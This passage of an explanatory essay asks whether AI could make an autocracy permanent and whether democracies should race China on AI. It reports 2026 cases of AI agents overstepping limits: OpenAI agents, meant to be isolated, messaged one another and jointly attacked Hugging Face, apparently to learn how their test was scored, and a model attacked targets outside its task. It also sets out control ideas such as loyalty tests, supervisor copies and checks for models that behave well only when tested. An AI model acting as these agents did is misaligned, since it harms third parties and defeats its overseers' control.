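Adding more posts of the same kind hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write freely, improved the model significantly. The Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that people on Weibo use coded language that seldom appears abroad, and that foreign data does not make up for what censorship removes. The two accounts are compatible if foreign data narrows the gap without closing it. Law adds that human censors still decide the ambiguous cases.

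This blind spot would matter most in a crisis. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts explains that people might suddenly start saying things the censors' AI had never seen. A regime that ruled the whole world would be worse off still, because no free country would remain to supply the missing examples. Its archives of free speech from before its victory would become less useful as people found new grievances and slang.

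### Could the AI find out for itself?

Yang tested software that learns from labelled examples. Powerful AI would need fewer examples and could check official claims against other evidence. It could have estimated the 1958 harvest from satellite photographs, the number of loaded grain trains and the weight of children at village clinics, without asking any official. Roberts makes the more modest claim that if machines gathered the information, a government would rely less on people with their own reasons to distort it.

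Censorship does not seem to have made Chinese AI models much worse at ordinary work. Roberts and her colleague Jennifer Pan both say that the models perform very well on most non-political tasks. But politics can come up during ordinary tasks too. Pan was using the Chinese model DeepSeek to plan her relatives' trip to the Great Wall when the conversation reached Mao, and the whole exchange disappeared, including the information about tickets. Practical subjects such as grain harvests can also become political when a leader has staked his reputation on them.

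A ruler would also have to want an honest adviser, and Peng's dismissal suggests that some do not. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people like, which can teach a model to flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. A dictator who rewarded only welcome answers would teach his AI to flatter him too. He might even trust it more than a human adviser, because he thought a machine had no reason to lie.

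A wiser dictator could gain a lot from AI if it were both competent and loyal, because he has to choose between these qualities in human subordinates. Farrell and colleagues' argument is therefore good evidence about regimes that feed censored data to today's software, but weak evidence that a regime with powerful AI would be ill-informed.

### Which mistakes would be fatal?

Even a terrible mistake need not end a regime. Mao was still China's leader when he died in 1976, and his party is still in power. One reader of Farrell's article similarly objected that a cohesive elite and close ties to the army have kept the Party in power since 1949, even though it has not had especially reliable data about public opinion.

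Misjudged wars have been more dangerous to dictators. Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 because they did not expect Britain to fight back. They lost the war and handed power to an elected government within 18 months.

An autocracy that had disarmed every rival could not lose a war to one, so it would survive many errors that would destroy an ordinary state. But no other state could help it recover. China relieved its famine in 1961 partly by buying grain from Canada and Australia, but a world government that ruined farming everywhere would have no foreign suppliers.

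Even rare mistakes could eventually bring the regime down. If it made one decision every ten years that had a 2 per cent chance of destroying it, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, even if nothing else threatened it. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, the risk from each decision would have to be about 0.1 per cent.

### Storing an aim

A regime could avoid every fatal mistake and still end up with different goals from its founder's. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* explains how AI might prevent this.

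The founder would first need to leave a record of his aims that could answer questions, either a copy of his mind or an AI that had learned his views. Written instructions leave too much out. For example, the people who wrote the Bible did not record enough of their views for us to know what they would think of technologies invented since.

The regime would then have to protect this record from damage. It could keep several copies of each piece of data, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differed from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage between checks, the chance that most of them are damaged is about one in 100,000 with five copies and one in 2 billion with eleven. The copies would have to be in different places, since one earthquake could destroy everything in a building. Modern error-correcting codes give the same protection with much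 less storage.

Finally, the regime would have to make sure that the AI systems doing its daily work still followed the stored aims. Forethought suggests often resetting them to an earlier state that had passed thorough tests. Some jobs need long experience, so the regime could not keep resetting the systems that did them. Instead, it could have less experienced copies supervise those systems and approve each important decision.

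The supervisors could also place a system in a simulated crisis to see whether it stayed loyal. The system might behave well only because it realised that the crisis was a test, so Forethought suggests that the supervisors also examine its internal computations for signs of this. They might not understand what they found. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a regime willing to accept the drawbacks could eventually build AI that was transparent enough.

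### When learning changes the aim

Forethought is more confident that a regime could store an aim than that it could keep AI systems loyal to it. Error correction protects data from damage, but it cannot stop an undamaged system from learning something that changes its aims. If an AI kept its aims in a separate file, engineers could protect that file. But human values seem to be mixed up with our habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's values may be too. Teaching such a system new facts about economics might also change its politics.

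New situations can also make an old aim ambiguous. Suppose a founder orders his AI systems to keep the Party in power forever, and three centuries later most Party members are digital copies of people who have died. One system might conclude that the Party still rules, and another that it has died out and needs to be founded again. Neither would have malfunctioned, and the record the founder left might not settle the question, because he never thought about it.

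Forethought proposes using fresh copies of the original AI to check for drift. If a fresh copy objects strongly to a fair summary of what an experienced system now believes, the experienced system has probably drifted.

A vote among many copies of the AI would correct random drift, because the rest would outvote the few that had drifted. It would not help if the same discovery changed every copy's views in the same way. Forethought suggests that a sufficiently cautious regime could keep its AI away from any argument that had this effect. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy, new technology and social change, though only a regime without rivals could safely do this.

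Rulers may not want to lock in their aims permanently. Forethought concedes that perhaps almost no one would build an institution to pursue a goal they could not later revise. China's history gives its rulers a reason to hesitate. Deng Xiaoping supported the Great Leap Forward in 1958, and about 25 years later his government abolished the communes. If the Party had locked in its aims of 1958, it would have locked in collective farming and might not have survived.

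A regime that can't correct its mistakes may be unable to abandon a policy that is destroying it, but the ability to correct them also allows it to reform itself out of existence. It could try to prevent this by fixing only its most basic aim, such as staying in power, and leaving everything else open. That may not be enough. Gorbachev also thought he was changing the means and keeping the end, and his reforms helped bring down the Soviet regime.

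### Would competition undo it?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. He later called the claim about stability one of the weakest points in his argument and admitted that he had no detailed technical study to support it. He still considers lock-in a real possibility because, like Forethought, he thinks technology could remove many of the past causes of change.

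Karnofsky is less sure that technology would end military competition. A government with complete control at home could still face threats from abroad and have to keep changing to meet them. He thinks this competition might continue indefinitely, or stop if attacking became too risky for anyone to try. He also points out that a society that stays open to change can choose lock-in later, but may never reopen once it has.

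The economist Robin Hanson criticised Karnofsky for neglecting competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), Hanson objects that MacAskill confuses two ways values could stop changing. One power might take over and forbid any others, or many powers might compete until the values that helped them win had displaced the rest. In the second case, a dictator's ideology would survive only if it made his state more competitive. Karnofsky takes Hanson's view to imply a world of beings who do almost nothing but work, because those who worked less would lose out.

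Hanson's point about competition is a serious problem for domestic lock-in, because a regime with rivals could not hold on to damaging beliefs for long. This point is weaker once one regime has disarmed all the others, but another of Hanson's arguments would still apply. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he observes that large software systems become harder to modify as they age, and he expects minds to become less flexible with experience too. A regime could replace an inflexible AI with a fresh copy, but it would then have to teach the copy everything that had happened since the founding, and the copy's aims could drift with each retraining.

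### What AI systems did in 2026

All these plans assume that the regime's AI does what its controllers intend. Forethought thinks ensuring this would be fairly easy for a dominant regime, because it would not need AI much more intelligent than people. Its systems could also be slow and expensive, since it could stop anyone else from using better ones. But a country could be that cautious only after it had won. During the race, it would be tempted to use powerful systems before it understood them.

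The leading AI systems were still unreliable in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

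In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Britain's AISI had tested that model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation with its safeguards against hacking switched off. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

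The incidents show that a leading developer could fail to notice for a week what hundreds of its agents were doing together. AISI's results suggest the problem does not necessarily shrink as models become more capable. None of this shows that AI systems want to overthrow anyone. METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI's test was scoring them. OpenAI also regained control, and it could pause its work while it improved its safeguards.

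An autocracy that relied on AI for its police, army and administration would be in a worse position than OpenAI, because it could not pause its systems without also stopping the work of the state. It might also run millions of drones on copies of one model, which would all share any flaw. A drone army could therefore stop obeying everywhere at once, whereas a human mutiny usually has to spread from one unit to another.

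If the regime's AI escaped its control, the regime's rule would end, but its subjects would not necessarily be free. If the AI were secretly loyal to a faction, some human would still be in charge. Forethought expects that if nobody solves alignment in time, the likeliest result is a world ruled by misaligned AI, with no return to ordinary politics. People would have a chance to regain their freedom only if the failure was limited, for example if the regime's drones stopped working instead of pursuing aims of their own.

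### Would the Chinese Communist Party hold AI back?

A regime that feared losing control might refuse to hand over so much to machines. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the Party is very afraid that someone inside or outside it will use AI to take its power. Shih pointed to a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Party's top committee, who said that China should not go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes are. Shih expects the Party to put people in government agencies and companies to stop an AI system if necessary. He is almost certain that DeepSeek already has such a team, because every major Chinese internet company does.

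Patel replied that the Party had so far been enthusiastic about AI. After DeepSeek's success, Xi met its founder, and Chinese technology companies rushed to adopt its model. Shih agreed that the government would spend heavily on AI, but thought it could develop ways to restrain the technology at the same time.

The Party may define AI danger too narrowly to prevent a real loss of control, because a model that avoids every forbidden subject can still deceive the people who run it. When Patel asked what would make officials shut AI down, Shih's example was an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that official standards for "AI safety" require companies to filter training data in ways that serve the Party's control of information. The project's *China's Global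 AI Firewall* reports that a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 was, at the time, the company's most tightly controlled model on political questions.

Whoever could switch the AI off would also have to notice the danger and dare to act. An engineer who doubted the leader's favourite system would be in much the same position as a Chinese county official who doubted the harvest figures in 1958. In 1975, an accident at a reactor near Leningrad revealed flaws in its design, but the Soviet authorities kept the accident secret. The operators at Chernobyl ran reactors of the same type, so they did not know about the flaws when one exploded in 1986.

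If the Party did build an effective way to stop its AI systems, the people who operated it would gain power over the ruler, just as the holders of a split command key would. The Party could avoid this by running the systems without a human-operated shutoff, but then nobody could stop them if they disobeyed.

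## Does the risk of permanent defeat justify racing?

Governments have to decide how fast to build AI long before anyone can know whether a victorious autocracy would keep control of its people and its machines. The argument for racing runs as follows:

1. If an autocracy won, its victory might be permanent.
2. Democracies can repair the harm that racing does to them.
3. Racing makes an autocratic victory less likely.
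4. Democracies should therefore race.

A country can refuse to race and still develop AI. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American policy of keeping a general technological advantage over China.

The first premise is only that defeat might be permanent. That is enough to start the argument, because a small chance of losing freedom for good could matter more than a large chance of ten bad years. But Katzke and Futerman point out that defeat is most likely to be permanent if AI gives its first owner overwhelming military power, and that such powerful AI is also the most dangerous kind to build in a hurry. Bauschard complains that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes it will obey its owners when he discusses China. These points don't prove that racing is the greater danger, but they do mean that both racing and not racing could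 lead to permanent losses.

### Can a democracy repair the damage?

Democracies have sometimes undone harm they did to themselves in the name of security. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013. A federal appeals court ruled it illegal in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it a month later. The press, the courts and Congress all helped end the programme, but only nearly 14 years after the attacks, and after a leak that the government treated as a crime. A secret AI project with a small staff would have fewer people who might leak.

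Some damage might be permanent. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI able to overpower foreign armies would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. The controller might be one company, the head of a project or part of the security services. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also lists the concentration of power in one person or company as a major risk.

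A dictator who took over a democracy that had won the race might be even harder to remove than a foreign one. Germany went from a democracy to a one-party dictatorship within six months in 1933, and foreign armies had to end the dictatorship. If a democracy had disarmed its rivals before a dictator took it over, no foreign army could remove him.

Advocates of racing can reply that elections, courts and divided power make such a takeover unlikely. An autocratic victory gives an unaccountable ruler the tools immediately, while a democratic victory does so only if somebody first overthrows the constitution, which has happened very rarely in rich democracies. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found in *Democracy and Development* (2000) that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed with an income per person above Argentina's 1975 level.

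South Korea shows how these defences work, and how AI could weaken them. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 members voted unanimously to end it, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. The court said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Armed machines would have carried out those orders in full. The democracies in Przeworski's study also had human soldiers and needed their citizens' work, so their record is weaker evidence about an automated state.

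A democracy could put protections in place before it had powerful AI. According to BestHub's summary, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes several, including banning fully autonomous weapons at home, closing the privacy gaps that let data brokers sell personal information in bulk, and ensuring people can get help from strong AI when the government acts against them. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligent system would also have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal commands. They doubt that anyone could work out how to do this during a race, because racing leaves little time and keeps the public uninformed.

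### Does racing make defeat less likely?

Bessent defends racing by saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). In the same article, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, says China is pushing for leadership in AI because it will never allow any country to dominate the field. If each side speeds up because the other does, the chance of defeat may stay the same, and both will have less time to make AI safe.

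By racing, a leader may also speed up its followers. Chinese companies copy American models and methods, and ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held each new model back for another six months of safety tests, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the gap might barely change.

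Giving up compute would shrink the American lead more. If each year of progress takes four times as much compute as the year before, a company that gave up a quarter of its compute would fall about two and a half months behind where it would have been, and one that gave up half would fall six months behind. Six months is nearly the whole American lead, although Chinese companies would also have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

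These estimates are rough, and they support a moderate slowdown better than a long halt. If American companies stopped for two years and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies would probably overtake them. The third premise is therefore plausible if the alternative to racing is stopping, but much weaker if it is slowing down by a few months.

### What else could be lost for good

Racing could also lead to loss of control over AI. If AI wiped out humanity, the loss would be permanent even without the conditions that a dictatorship needs to last. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of this within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). This is his personal judgement of the risk from all AI development, not just the risk that racing adds.

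Katzke and Futerman give two reasons why racing would make losing control of AI more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage, and methods of controlling it might not keep up. Competition would also push states to move people and money from safety work to making AI more capable.

Amodei replies that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". If he is right, keeping the more reckless developer from leading could lower the risk for everyone. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months before he wrote this, and he admits that similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic.

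Racing could also cause a great-power war, if a rival attacked before the leader's AI was ready. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei had earlier called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", and argue that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to worry. A nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people without being a permanent loss, since survivors might rebuild free societies within a century or two. Of the possible outcomes of such a war, only a collapse without recovery would be comparable to permanent defeat.

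### How much to slow down, and with whom

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, tries to slow AI down without giving up the American lead. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

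- **Embedded evaluators:** independent experts work inside each leading AI company and check what it does. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

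Amodei also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. ChinaTalk estimates that lead at six to seven months, roughly half of the year that is the shorter period he hopes for. He therefore wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by denying China chips and stopping distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. If these measures completely stopped Chinese companies from copying, the lead might eventually reach 13 or 14 months, which would be enough for a one-year slowdown.

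But the measures that widen the lead may make the third step harder. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Others distrust the proposal's source. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

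Katzke and Futerman reject the race altogether. They describe the choice facing the United States and China as a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

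The result depends on how much winning alone is worth. Katzke and Futerman give a lone racer only 2 points because they expect it to risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. If winning alone were worth 9 points, a country would hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would too. If it were worth more than 10, the country would race whatever its rival did. Trump seems to see it that way. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins".

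The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a similar model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In it, the more the winner stands to gain, the less room there is for an agreement, and a country that is behind stops sprinting when it grows more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. That would be a reason to tell Beijing about American accidents. Amodei's essay spends one sentence on doing so and three paragraphs on chips.

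Any agreement would need verification. The newspaper points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that China would therefore cheat and a deal would slow only the United States.

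In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, some researchers propose to get round this by having chipmakers stop producing chips that can train new models and make only those that run approved ones. Anyone who cheated would then need to divert hundreds of thousands of older chips for months or years. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, but concede that this depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. China would also have to accept limits on a chip industry it is trying hard to build.

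Fist, Khan and colleagues take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. They would extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, and develop verification technology in case both sides later want a deal.

### How much added risk is too much?

Suppose, for illustration, that racing cuts the chance of an autocratic victory from 20 to 10 per cent, and that such a victory would be permanent with probability q. Racing then cuts the risk of permanent defeat by 10q percentage points. It lowers the total risk of permanent loss only if it adds less than 10q points of risk in other ways, which is 5 points if q is 0.5 and 1 point if q is 0.1.

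The limit is lower if a winning democracy could itself become a dictatorship. Suppose racing makes it 30 percentage points more likely that one democracy ends up dominant, because fewer races end in a balance of power, and that someone seizes control from within in a tenth of those cases. That adds 3 points to the risk of autocracy. If a domestic autocracy is as likely to last as a foreign one, racing reduces the risk of permanent loss by 7q points instead of 10q.

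| Chance that an autocratic victory is permanent (q) | Limit if the democratic winner stays democratic | Limit if one in ten such winners does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 points | 6.3 points |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 3.5 points |
| 0.1 | 1 point | 0.7 points |

If someone seized control in a third of those cases, racing would not reduce the risk of permanent autocracy, whatever the value of q. Whether a democratic victory is safer than an autocratic one therefore depends on how well a democracy can guard against its own leaders, and very little on how long a dictatorship would last.

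Hinton puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. If racing accounted for a quarter of that, it would add 2.5 to 5 percentage points. That is far too much to justify racing if q is 0.1, and close to the limit if q is 0.5.

A higher probability that defeat would be permanent (q) does not always favour racing, because AI powerful enough to make defeat permanent would probably also be harder to control. Suppose q rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but the risk that racing adds rises from 0.5 to 6 percentage points. The benefit of racing grows fivefold while the added risk grows twelvefold, so racing can go from worthwhile to harmful.

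The example also leaves out any third option. If q is 0.5 and racing adds 4 percentage points of risk of permanent loss from other causes, the total risk is 9 per cent, slightly better than the 10 per cent from not racing. But a verified slowdown that left a 15 per cent chance of autocratic victory and added no other risk would reduce the total to 7.5 per cent.

It also treats all permanent losses as equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. If extinction is twice as bad as permanent dictatorship, racing can add only half as many percentage points of extinction risk and still be justified, or 2.5 points when q is 0.5.

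Finally, the example ignores harms that are serious but temporary. If q is 0.1, nine in ten of the autocratic victories that racing prevents would have ended eventually, but one that lasted eighty years would still be a catastrophe. Counting these victories strengthens the case for racing. The example also leaves out nuclear wars from which humanity would recover, and counting those weakens the case. Slowing down could also cause deaths by delaying new medicines. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.
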